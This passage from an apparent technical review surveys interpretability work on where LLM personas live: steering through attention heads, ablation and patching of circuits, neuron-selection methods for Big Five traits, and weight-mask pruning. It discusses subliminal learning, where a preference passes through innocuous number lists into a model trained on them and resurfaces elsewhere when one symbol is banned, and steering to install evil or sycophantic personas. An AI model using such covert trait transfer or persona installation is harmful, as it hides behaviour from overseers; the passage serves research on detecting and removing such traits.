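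$$s_{\ell,i} = \big\langle f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^O_{\ell,i},\; f(\mathrm{MHA}_\ell) \big\rangle ,$$

where $\mathrm{MHA}_\ell$ is the output of the whole attention layer. This dot product is large when the head's own persona direction is long and points the same way as the layer's. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so the scores in one layer add up to the squared length of the layer's persona direction. We can therefore think of each score as the head's share of that direction. A head that pushes the other way has a negative share.

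In layer 20 of Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 had the highest scores for every persona. In layer 14 of Llama, the top heads were 24, 30 and 32. Ranking by cosine instead of dot product gave the same top heads, so large outputs alone don't explain their rank. The paper names them Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them raised the trait scores, but the most effective of the three varied by persona.

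The score takes far less computation than patching, because one set of recorded activations is enough to score every head. But it only measures agreement with the output of the head's own layer. A head can score highly in a layer that has no influence on the persona, so the method depends on the steering experiment that selected the layer.

The abstract's phrase "only three heads" also needs correcting for Qwen. The paper steered heads 3, 5 and 28 for five of the personas, but heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 for hallucination. It therefore used six heads in two layers to cover all six personas in Qwen, while in Llama it used the same three heads for all six.

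### Steering through three heads

The paper's purpose was to steer a persona without ruining the text. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each reply from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence, across 200 replies per persona and five runs. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on 92.8% of trait comparisons and 91.7% of coherence comparisons. These comparisons were easy because each pair contained one reply the judge had scored above 80 and one it had scored between 10 and 30.

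Strong steering in the residual stream made the replies incoherent. In one example, Qwen was given a humorous system prompt and a question about recycling, and its unsteered reply scored 78.3 for coherence. Adding the humorous direction at a strength of 1 lowered the score to 45.6. At a strength of 2 the score was 2.2, and the reply was largely the word "like". But MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the replies incoherent. If the tolerance on the capability score $U$ in the formal problem were defined on MMLU, a model that can no longer write coherently would meet it.

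The paper compared five steering targets: the three heads alone, the three heads plus heads with negative scores, the whole attention output, the residual stream after the attention layer, and the residual stream after the feed-forward layer. For each target, it varied the steering strength and computed the average trait score attainable with coherence at 80 or above. Each of six personas was both installed under neutral prompts and suppressed under persona prompts, giving twelve conditions per model.

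Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For installing the humorous persona in Qwen, it scored 60.7, against 29.6 for steering the residual stream after attention and 17.8 for steering it after the feed-forward layer. Llama's three exceptions were all attempts to install a harmful persona, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. When amplifying harmful personas, steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered scores less on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. According to the paper, harmful replies depend on more than style.

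The paper also gives a more conservative version of the score, and the table shows its values for the three heads. In the suppression rows, a higher number means less of the persona remained.

| Three heads | Evil | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Humorous | Loser | Passionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, install | 2.3 | 31.5 | 59.8 | 40.8 | 9.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen, suppress | 100.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 73.5 |
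| Llama, install | 6.1 | 23.0 | 25.6 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 93.1 |
| Llama, suppress | 99.8 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 72.0 |

Steering three heads suppressed the evil persona almost completely but hardly installed it. The other steering options also did poorly at installing evil in Qwen, scoring at most 3.8. By contrast, the passionate persona was easy to bring out from almost anywhere, and steering the residual stream after the feed-forward layer scored 90.0 in Qwen.

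How much do these results tell us about the heads themselves? Less than it seems, for a reason that follows from the arithmetic of attention. Steering a set of heads $S$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the layer's output to

$$\mathrm{MHA}'_\ell = \mathrm{MHA}_\ell + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^O_{\ell,i} .$$

The added term is the same vector whatever the text. In Qwen2.5 and Llama the attention output goes straight into the residual stream, so steering three heads has the same effect as adding this vector to the residual stream after the attention layer. The vector would work just as well if the three heads produced nothing on the prompt. The comparison between sites after attention is therefore a comparison between vectors, and it shows that the part of the persona direction that comes from three heads makes a better steering vector than the whole direction.

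An edit to three heads of Qwen2.5-7B performs better than a full steering vector for the residual stream, even though it can add much less information about the persona from outside the model. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so the edit contains 384, or 6,144 bits at 16 bits each. This is about a ninth of the 57,344 bits in the steering vector. The result does not show that the model needs these heads to produce a persona. Adding more heads could also make the edit less effective. Including the two opposing heads of layer 20 lowered the score for the humorous persona in Qwen from 60.7 to 41.1.

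### Ablating and retraining heads

An ablation test is better evidence of what the model itself uses. With the persona prompts in place, *Steering at the Source* set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero at every token of both prompt and reply. It started with heads in layer 20, then added heads from layers 15 and 19, and the trait scores fell sharply. The scores barely changed when it zeroed random heads or high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed steady throughout. Instruction following held up with heads in layers 20 and 15 off, but the paper doesn't make this claim for layer 19. Llama showed the same pattern, again with heads from three layers.

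So the removal set is larger than the steering set. If the heads from layer 20 are the three named above, the removal set has at least five heads, because each of the other two layers contributed at least one. It may not be minimal, because the experiment added heads in a fixed order and did not test whether the set still worked without some of the earlier ones.

The removal was also not specific to one persona. The same heads ranked highest for malice, flattery and jokes, so ablating them to remove malice would probably also remove the jokes. These heads seem to affect whatever style the prompt requests. They may act more as a general channel from the system prompt to the reply's style than as a store for any one character.

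The heads were harder to identify in two larger models. In Google's gemma-3-12b-it, the persona directions turned several times, and steering worked at the attention outputs of layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. Within layer 24, heads 7 and 8 had the highest contribution scores, but steering head 2 was also effective. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, the persona directions had no clear turn. Attention layers 27, 32 and 39 all had strong effects, and the best layer depended on the trait. Heads 10 and 22 raised the trait score most, which only partly matched the contribution scores.

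The paper suggests that a larger model has room to spread one function over more layers. That is possible, but the two larger models also differ from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in architecture, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Whatever the reason, the figure of three heads found in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B does not carry over to the larger models.

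Researchers can also retrain heads instead of silencing them. Pinpoint tuning, the method mentioned earlier for reducing sycophancy, updates about 4% of a model's heads. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, that would be 31 heads with about 28 million trainable weights. That many weights are enough to encode a new persona, so the method's success is only weak evidence about which heads carried the original one.

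### The circuit behind a prompted preference

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, traced a prompted trait through the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. They used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and tested simpler traits than the six personas: a love of one of eight rare animals or one of eight emotions. They told the model in the system prompt, for instance, that it loved ravens and thought about them constantly, then had it continue a list of three-digit numbers or other symbols without using words.

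Kim and Choi studied subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs never mention. A model that "loves" ravens writes slightly different numbers from one with a neutral prompt, and this is enough to pass on some of the preference. Kim and Choi tried to stop this by banning the digit that the model overproduced most. The model then overproduced a new symbol in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, the model often wrote the animal's name outright. They call this the balloon effect, since a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. The same problem can affect tests of a removal set, because a trait score that covers only one form of expression can drop to zero while the model still expresses the trait in another.

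The researchers looked for the components responsible by patching activations from a run with the neutral prompt into a run with the trait prompt, using the same question and answer in both. Their results repeatedly use two measures. The name signal is how much the trait prompt raises the model's score for the trait's name at positions where the model is writing numbers. The identity signal is the part of the change that distinguishes one trait from another, such as raven from snail.

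Information about the trait travels along two routes. On one, eight heads in layers 10 to 22 of Qwen copy it from the system prompt to the tokens of the user's question. Patching these heads at the question tokens left 43% of the name signal in Qwen and 49% in Llama, while patching random heads left 96% to 100%. Another sixteen heads (1.4% of Qwen's 1,152), which Kim and Choi call relay heads, bring the information into the answer. About 90% of their contribution comes from the commas and spaces between the numbers.

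Patching the relay heads during generation greatly reduced the overt signs of the trait. With digits banned, the share of answers containing the trait's name fell from 9.2% to 1.3% for ravens, from 21.4% to 1.4% for chub (a fish) and from 48% to 2.9% for the colour orange. The patch failed for ice, a word the model was already likely to write, where the share fell only from 94.6% to 74.8%. It also left 95% to 96% of the difference between two traits of the same family. That difference depends mostly on the other route, in which eight late heads copy the trait word directly from the system prompt to the answer. Patching these identity heads left 51% to 66% of the difference, while patching the eight heads that write to the question tokens left 91% to 102%.

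Other heads oppose the trait. When Kim and Choi patched four such heads in each model, the name signal rose to 111–127% of its original size in Qwen and 103–110% in Llama. The Llama range overlaps with the 94–106% range for random heads, so the evidence there is weaker. Opposing heads also appeared in the GPT-2 circuit for names and in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. They complicate any count of the heads that carry a persona, because an edit that includes an opposing head partly cancels its own effect.

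These results also help explain how a prompted trait persists over a reply. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt removed 84% of the shift that the trait had caused. The model apparently has to retrieve the trait for each new token, rather than taking it on once and keeping it. This agrees with Xu's finding that an edit at the last token of the prompt barely affected a persona. In Qwen, the reply also contributes, since the answer written so far increased attention to the trait word by about 18%. Llama showed no such feedback.

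### The 128 components

Kim and Choi then asked how many components make up the whole circuit. They counted each attention head and each whole feed-forward output twice, once at question tokens and once at answer tokens, which gives 2,376 components in Qwen and 1,400 in Llama. They ranked the components on half of the traits and tested the ranking on the other half.

For the identity signal, the top 128 components passed both tests. At least 90% of the signal remained when only these components kept their values from the trait run and the rest had neutral values, and at most 20% remained when this was reversed. The set is therefore both an installation set and a removal set, if we take those percentages as thresholds and accept copied activations as the edit. Kim and Choi chose the ranking on number lists, but it also reproduced the identity signal in the other five formats, with 128 to 256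 components, so the circuit is less likely to be an accident of one task.

The number of components needed depends on the signal. Reproducing the trait's name and the size of the numbers required 256 components in Qwen and 256 to 512 in Llama, so the circuit covers 5% to 11% of Qwen's components and 9% to 37% of Llama's. Within it, Kim and Choi describe 16 components as the necessary core for the name and 32 as the core for the number values. If neutralising the core is enough to remove the signal, removing the name takes only 16 components, compared with 256 to reproduce it.

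These sets may not be minimal, because each one is the first $k$ entries of a ranking, and some of those components may be redundant. The reported sizes are all powers of two, which suggests that the search doubled the size at each step. If so, the threshold for identity could be anywhere from 65 to 128.

Llama also directly violates monotonicity, the condition behind the proofs by Hadad and colleagues. Patching 128 components there raised the name signal to 143% of its original value instead of lowering it. Kim and Choi found that replacing only part of the information at the question tokens left a mixture that later components amplified. When they replaced all of it, the signal dropped to 21%. A search that adds one component at a time and stops when the score gets worse could therefore end before finding a set that works.

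The preference resembles a persona in that it brings related properties with it. Across 28 animals, models that "loved" large or fast ones wrote more high numbers, with correlations of about 0.5 for both body weight and speed. But the late heads that copied the animal's name carry the subject of the preference more than the preference itself. They copied the name with the same strength, to within 2%, whether the prompt expressed love or hate for the animal, and the attitude was present elsewhere in the model's activations. Because a persona consists mainly of attitudes, the size of this circuit is not a reliable guide to the size of a circuit for cruelty or flattery.

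Patching did affect what the model passed on. Kim and Choi had Qwen write number lists with either a raven prompt or a snail prompt, trained fresh copies of the model on the lists, and compared how much the copies preferred one name to the other. Patching the relay heads while Qwen wrote the lists cut this difference by 46% (95% confidence interval 20% to 72%). Patching relay and identity heads together, 20 heads in all, cut it by 52%. Patching 20 random late heads, a good control, had no detectable effect across the same 35 datasets. The relay heads had also been selected with prompts about size that mentioned neither animal. But the test covered only one pair of animals in one model, and about half of the transfer remained after patching.

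The circuit also seems specific to prompted traits. Kim and Choi installed the same animal preferences by fine-tuning on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the raven." The trait then depended mainly on neurons in the late feed-forward layers, which raised the probability of the first fragment of the animal's name at every position. Restoring the original output weights in six late layers removed 39% to 71% of the effect, compared with 1% to 3% for middle layers. A set of heads found with system prompts may therefore be the wrong one for repairing a fine-tuned model.

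### Why the counts differ

The table lists the main sets from both papers. The first two rows concern personas in Qwen2.5-7B, and the others concern preferences in Qwen3-4B. The row with six heads comes from an additional test by Kim and Choi. They took the heads most responsible for writing the trait's name and replaced each head's output with its average.

| Set | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | Add a fixed vector at every reply token | Best steering in most conditions |
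| Heads in 3 layers | Set outputs to zero at all tokens | Trait scores fall sharply |
| 6 heads | Replace outputs with averages | "Orange" in 1.7% of answers, down from 48% |
| 8 mid-layer heads | Patch at question tokens | 43% of the name signal left |
| 8 identity heads | Patch at answer tokens | 51% to 66% of the difference between traits left |
| 16 relay heads | Patch at answer tokens | "Orange" in 2.9% of answers, down from 48% |
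| 128 components | Patch these, or patch all others | At most 20% of identity left, or at least 90% kept |

The difference in editing method accounts for much of the gap between 3 and 128. A steering vector supplies the persona from outside at whatever strength the researcher chooses, so it needs only one place where it will affect later layers. Patching is limited to the strength of what the model produced under the other prompt. A patched set therefore has to include most of the components that contributed to the trait to reproduce it, and has to cover both routes to remove it.

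Whether a set of heads counts as a removal set also depends on the threshold. Eight mid-layer heads would qualify for the name signal if removing half of it were enough, but the 43% that remains is more than twice the limit Kim and Choi applied to the 128 components. *Steering at the Source* set no threshold for its ablation, and a steering comparison doesn't need one because it only ranks the options. The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. The relay patch left 95% to 96% of the difference between traits when the model processed a fixed text, but it cut the contrast between raven and snail in freely generated numbers to 39%. This is probably because each changed token in free generation also alters everything that follows.

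The units are not comparable either. A head that matters at both question and answer tokens counts twice among the 2,376, so the 128 components could be as few as 64 distinct heads and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward output and a head each count as one component, but in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one feed-forward layer has as many weights as about 220 heads. Heads in Qwen2.5-7B are also not fully separate, because they share keys and values in groups of seven. The three heads used for hallucination (heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19) belong to the same group, so they would count as one unit if groups were counted instead of heads.

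After these adjustments, the two papers still differ in their models and traits, and neither paper's results can resolve that difference. A fair comparison would patch the three heads of Qwen2.5-7B with their own outputs under a neutral prompt and report what share of the trait score remains.

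## Neurons that carry personality traits

The preferences that Kim and Choi installed by fine-tuning depended mainly on neurons rather than attention heads. Researchers looking for neurons that carry a persona have mostly worked with the Big Five, the standard traits of personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait covers a range of habits, so it is fairly close to a persona feature. Two methods applied to the same model give counts of about 43,000 and 1,400 neurons per trait.

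### Counting how often a neuron fires

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called NPTI in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. They wrote roughly 36,000 questions per trait and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them as someone high or low in the trait. They then compared how often each neuron fired in the two kinds of reply.

In Llama models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers. If $x$ is the input to a feed-forward layer, the layer computes

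$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,u_i(x)\,v_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the neuron's gate, $u_i$ is the second factor and $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. NPTI counts a neuron as firing when its gate is above zero. Let $P_i^+$ be the share of tokens on which neuron $i$ fires in high-trait replies, and $P_i^-$ the share in low-trait replies. The neuron joins the high-trait set if $\delta_i = P_i^+ - P_i^-$ is above 0.1, and the low-trait set if it is below $-0.1$. To strengthen the trait, the method changes the gates to

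$$g_i' = \begin{cases} g_i + \gamma\, a_i\, f(\delta_i) & \text{if } \delta_i > 0.1 \\ \min(0, g_i) & \text{if } \delta_i < -0.1 \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(|\delta| - 0.15)}} .$$

Here $a_i$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal activation and $\gamma$ is the strength, which Deng and colleagues set to 1.4. The function $f$ gives 38% of the full push to a neuron just past the threshold and 92% to a neuron with a difference of 0.4. To weaken the trait, the method swaps the roles of the two sets.

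ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 for each direction of a trait, and the trait score is the sum of the two grades. An unedited model scores about 6 out of 10, because a reply that gets 4 as extraverted gets 2 as introverted. NPTI and a prompt describing the personality in detail both averaged 9.43 over the five traits, and fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter averaged 9.61. Human judges ranked the three methods about equally.

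This test installs a persona in both directions, since pushing extraversion down produces an introvert. A set of neurons that removes a persona would have to return a model that is acting extraverted to its normal character. The experiment also boosts one set of neurons and silences the other in the same edit, so we can't tell from the trait score whether either set would be enough alone.

### Selecting by effect size and magnitude

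Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, suspected that many of these neurons had little to do with personality. Their method needs only 1,000 questions per trait, each asked once with a high-trait description and once with a low-trait one. It records the full product $h_i = g_i u_i$ at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For each neuron it computes the mean difference $s_i$ and Cohen's $d$, which is the same difference measured in standard deviations:

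$$s_i = \bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-}, \qquad d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{i,+}^2 + \sigma_{i,-}^2)/2}} .$$

A neuron has to pass two tests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $|d_i|$ must be above 0.8 and $|s_i|$ must be in the top 0.5%. The edit then adds a scaled copy of the mean difference to each selected neuron,

$$h_i' = h_i \pm \gamma\, s_i ,$$

with a plus sign to raise the trait and a minus sign to lower it. The table gives the average counts that Zheng and colleagues report for both methods, with the last two rows calculated from them.

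| Neurons per trait, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPTI | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| High-trait set | 21,223 | 711 |
| Low-trait set | 22,140 | 713 |
| Both sets | 43,363 | 1,424 |
| Share of all 458,752 neurons | 9.5% | 0.3% |

Zheng and colleagues report editing about 0.5% of neurons, or about 70 per layer. Both figures count the two sets together, but only in the 20 layers they edited (12 to 31), which contain 286,720 neurons. The 1,424 edited neurons make up 0.3% of the whole model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they edited about 92 neurons in each of 14 layers, or 0.24% of that model's neurons. They had to lower the threshold for $d$ to 0.3 in that model because the activation differences were weaker.

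The magnitude test almost entirely determines which neurons are selected. In layer 12 of the Llama model, 29% of neurons pass the effect-size test for an average trait, and 40% pass it for openness. In the two cases that Zheng and colleagues plotted, the effect-size test rejects only 1% to 4% of the neurons that pass the magnitude test. They conclude that the neurons that pass both tests are specific to personality and play no part in general language processing. But neither test measures what a neuron does on other text, so a neuron that also matters for arithmetic could easily pass both.

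Because $s_i$ is a constant, DPN-LE amounts to adding 20 steering vectors, one per layer, each built from about 70 neurons. As with steering through three attention heads, its success doesn't show that the model itself uses those neurons. NPTI doesn't add a constant vector, because the effect of changing a gate depends on $u_i$, which depends on the text.

### Fewer neurons or a weaker push

Zheng and colleagues argue that their smaller set controls personality almost as well as NPTI and does less damage. The table shows their averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the losses in percentage points.

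| Measure | NPTI | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| Trait score (out of 10) | 9.43 | 9.11 |
| Fluency (out of 10) | 9.86 | 9.08 |
| GSM8K loss, high trait | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| GSM8K loss, low trait | 40.8 | 5.1 |

The DPN-LE column combines results from two different edits. The maths scores come from an edit at strength 0.8, which has a trait score of only 8.02. The trait score of 9.11 apparently comes from strengths between 0.8 and 1.5, chosen separately for each trait and direction. The edit at 0.8 lost 10.3 and 5.1 points on GSM8K and achieved 59% of NPTI's shift in personality, measured from the unedited score of 6. NPTI used a strength of 1.4 throughout, but the two methods' strengths are not on the same scale, because NPTI multiplies a neuron's near-maximum activation and DPN-LE multiplies a difference between averages.

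The NPTI trait and fluency scores come from the paper by Deng and colleagues, so a different run of the judge produced them. Both teams also tested a one-adjective prompt, which averaged 8.39 in one paper and 8.69 in the other. That difference of 0.30 is about as large as the 0.32 between the two methods, so their scores of 9.43 and 9.11 are too close to rank them reliably.

Estimates of how much NPTI hurts maths also differ. For low openness, Zheng and colleagues measured a loss of 66 points on GSM8K, while Deng and colleagues measured 4.1 for the same model, trait and strength. Averaged over all traits, Deng and colleagues' losses were 1.0 point for the high direction and 2.6 for the low direction. If those figures are right, NPTI does less damage than DPN-LE. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, used a variant of NPTI at a similar strength and found GSM8K scores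 between 69.3% and 79.8%, compared with 78.8% for the unedited model. Two of the three papers therefore found modest losses. Differences in prompts or answer extraction could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this.

Some of the loss in capability may also come from the persona itself. Wei and colleagues note that a model steered toward low openness sometimes refuses to take part in a task. Deng and colleagues found that a model made neurotic lost 7 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and that its explanations became anxious and unsure. We can't tell from a capability score whether the edit damaged the model's knowledge or installed a persona that makes poor use of it.

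Zheng and colleagues tested whether DPN-LE does less damage because it edits fewer neurons or because it edits them less strongly. They varied each factor while holding the other fixed, and the most useful combinations are below.

| Neurons per edited layer | Strength | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
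| 0.5% | 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 |
| 3% | 1.0 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

At a fixed strength, each extra neuron adds to the total push, so a fair test of the effect of the number of neurons has to compensate for this. The last two rows come closest to such a test, and the smaller set at higher strength is slightly better on both measures. But which set is more fluent depends on the trait. For extraversion, fluency was 7.61 with the smaller set and 5.16 with the larger one, while for openness it was 5.56 and 6.77, with nearly equal trait scores. The experiment that varied the number of neurons didn't include GSM8K, so it can't explain the maths results.

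A weaker push probably explains part of the gain. When a variant of DPN-LE pushed lower-ranked neurons up to 25% less, the high-trait loss on GSM8K fell from 10.3 to 7.1 points, although the low-trait loss rose from 5.1 to 5.9. At a strength of 0.8, DPN-LE is as fluent as NPTI, but its trait score is 1.4 lower. Neither paper reports a matched random control, so it isn't known how well 1,424 arbitrary neurons would do.

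The number of neurons needed to install a trait depends heavily on the score at which the trait counts as installed. Editing 0.1% of the neurons in each edited layer, fewer than 290 in all, gave a neuroticism score of 8.81 and a fluency score of 9.91. Editing the same share raised the agreeableness score only to 6.82. With a threshold of 8.5, that share would be enough to install neuroticism but not agreeableness.

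### Neurons that change with the topic

Wei and colleagues asked whether the same neurons carry a trait in every situation. They sorted the questions from Deng and colleagues into 30 topics, such as money, music and dating, and applied the same 10-point rule within each topic. The selected neurons differed by topic in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When they projected the firing rates of these neurons onto a few main axes, some topics within one trait were about as far apart as two different traits. Related topics tended to be close together, so the differences were not purely random.

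A trait may therefore have no single minimal set. A set that installs extraversion in conversations about music may be larger than necessary for conversations about money, or may lack neurons that matter there. A removal set that has to work on every topic would be at least as large as the smallest set for any one topic, and possibly much larger.

However, the distances overstate the problem. They come from raw firing rates, and a neuron that responds to words about music will fire more in conversations about music whatever the persona. The 10-point threshold also exaggerates differences between topics, because a neuron with a difference of 11 points on one topic and 9 on another is selected for the first but not the second, even though the two values are close. A more direct test would be to edit the neurons selected for one topic and measure the trait on another.

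The steering results suggest that a fixed set of neurons works nearly as well as one adjusted to each question. For a new question, Wei and colleagues estimate its similarity to each of the 30 topics and push each topic's neurons in proportion. This method's average trait score was 9.59, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, and 9.26 compared with 9.09 on a new benchmark with more varied situations. Most of the first gain came from openness, where the score rose from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness fell from 9.64 to 9.36.

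It is also unclear whether matching the topic caused the improvement. The formula weights topics by a softmax over cosine similarities, which gives fairly even weights. If the similarities ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, the closest topic would get only 1.5 times the weight of the most distant one. The edit would then mostly push neurons according to how many topics had selected them, which might help by filtering out unreliable ones. In a check of the topic matching on the original benchmark, the right topic was among the top two for 6.1% of agreeableness questions, compared with 6.7% by guessing, and for 20.6% of openness questions.

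### Where personas separate and overlap

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for personas by layer instead of by neuron. They studied 14 personas: the Big Five traits, five ethical theories and four political positions. For each one, they ran 300 statements that such a person would agree with and 300 that did not fit the persona through three 32-layer models. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each statement and measured how far apart the two groups were.

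The groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. A silhouette score of 1 means the groups are cleanly separated, and 0 means they overlap. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score for agreeableness rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last. Zheng and colleagues found that opposite traits began to separate at layer 12 of the same model, but they had prompted it to act in character, whereas this study only gave it statements as input.

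The most effective layers to edit can come before the layers where a trait separates clearly. The neurons that Deng and colleagues selected were concentrated in the deeper layers, but when they edited only a few layers at a time, the middle layers had the largest effect. *Steering at the Source* also found the effective attention layer near the middle of a similar Llama model. Later layers may show the trait clearly because they contain its consequences, such as the words the model is about to write.

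Cintas and colleagues then searched the last layer of the Llama model for the positions in the residual stream that best identified each persona. Each position is one of the 4,096 numbers in the stream itself, not a feed-forward neuron. The table shows how many of these positions all the personas in a group shared and how many belonged to only one persona.

| Group | Shared by all | Unique to one persona |
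|---|---|---|
| Five ethical theories | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 |
| Four political positions | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 |
| Big Five traits | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 |

Cintas and colleagues found the most overlap among the ethical theories, for example between moral nihilism and utilitarianism. Among the political personas, conservative and liberal overlapped most. Since they disagree on most questions, the shared activation positions probably encode whether a statement is about politics, not which side it takes. Editing those positions would affect both personas. Cintas and colleagues describe their results as correlations and did not edit the model.

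### Why neurons may be the wrong unit

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns across many neurons, one for each feature. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features with the patterns

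$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Switching off the first neuron removes $f_1$ but also shortens $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 87% of their length. Removing $f_2$ completely requires switching off both neurons, which also removes $f_1$ and $f_3$. If we instead subtract the part of the activation that lies along $f_2$, that feature disappears and the other two keep 87% of their length. The smallest set that removes $f_2$ therefore has two members if we count neurons and one if we count directions.

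The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that personality traits overlap in a similar way. In layer 12 of the Llama model, their effect-size test selects between 3,067 and 5,799 of the 14,336 neurons for each trait, which is at least a fifth of the layer. The five lists have 20,675 entries in total, so many neurons must appear on more than one list. Some of this overlap may come from the traits themselves, since a description of a disagreeable person may also sound neurotic. Even so, the figures don't suggest that each trait has its own small group of neurons. The magnitude test produces short lists only because it keeps just the largest differences. One alternative is to search over directions or sparse autoencoder latents, which researchers train to respond to one feature each.

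### What correlation cannot show

All of these methods select neurons whose activity differs between high-trait and low-trait text. Such a neuron may help produce the trait, but it may also respond to the description in the prompt or to a habit of speech that accompanies the trait. In a sample reply that Wei and colleagues print, the model that NPTI has made agreeable writes "walkin'" and "thinkin'". The selected neurons apparently include some for folksy speech, which a judge may well mistake for warmth. The selection can also miss neurons that matter. For example, NPTI only counts whether a neuron fires, so it can overlook one that fires equally often in both kinds of reply but more strongly in one.

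NPTI and DPN-LE both push activations toward the trait from outside, so their trait scores don't show which neurons the model needs to express the trait. An ablation test like the one *Steering at the Source* ran on heads would show this.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) show that a neuron can correlate with a trait without giving much control over the output. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and had it name the trait each one describes. For each trait, they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated its statements from the rest. They then set the neurons for a chosen wrong trait to very high values and those for the right trait to very low ones.

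For some traits, the answer of a probe reading the model's activations changed to the chosen trait in more than 80% of cases. The model's own answer changed to the chosen trait in about 50% of cases at best. This rate varied more between traits, and the answer sometimes changed to a third trait instead. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gap for steering vectors. They detected Big Five traits well but controlled them unreliably, and explicit personality instructions in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors.

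Harada and Hamada also found that the neuron sets for different traits overlapped much less than chance, which seems to contradict the evidence for shared neurons. But their ranking penalises a neuron that responds to two traits, because statements about the second trait count as errors for the first. The task also tests whether the model recognises a trait in a sentence, which it could do without showing that trait in its replies. The interventions also used large sets, the top 30% of neurons in a layer or in the whole model, which is about a hundred times the share that DPN-LE edits.

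## Weight masks and training that confines a trait to chosen weights

Editing one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct affects about 12,000 weights, and many of them may have nothing to do with the persona. Searching over single weights could avoid this, but a model has billions, too many to test one by one. Some researchers therefore score every weight of a trained model with a formula that is quick to compute and keep the weights that score highest. Others control training so that a capability or habit ends up in weights they chose beforehand.

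### Persona masks

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model already contains a subnetwork for each persona, and that deleting the other weights makes the model express that persona. They adapt pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its less useful weights to zero. Their method involves no training and uses only 128 sentences that fit the persona.

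Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ in one of the model's matrices, and let $A_j$ be the average size of input $j$ on the persona text. The score of the weight is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\, A_j .$$

For each output, the method keeps the $K = \lfloor (1-\rho)\,n \rfloor$ weights with the highest scores, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\rho$ is the sparsity, the share of weights to delete. Ye and colleagues apply this rule to all attention and feed-forward matrices, but not to the token embeddings or the final output matrix. They call this version Wanda, after an existing pruning method. A second version, Sparse, also accounts for the variance of the inputs.

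A small example shows how the rule works. Suppose a matrix has two outputs and three inputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & -0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On introverted text the average input sizes are $(1, 2, 1)$, and on extraverted text they are $(1, 1, 2)$. The scores are then

$$S_{\text{intro}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 1.0 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 1.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{extra}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.5 & 0.8 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

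At a sparsity of 0.6, $K$ is 1, so each row keeps one weight. Both masks keep 2.0 in the first row. In the second row, the introvert mask keeps 0.8 and the extravert mask keeps $-0.6$. The first row is the same in both masks because both scores depend on the size of the weight, and a large enough weight stays in the mask whatever the text.

For opposed personas, Ye and colleagues use a contrastive score that depends on how much the inputs differ between the two kinds of text:

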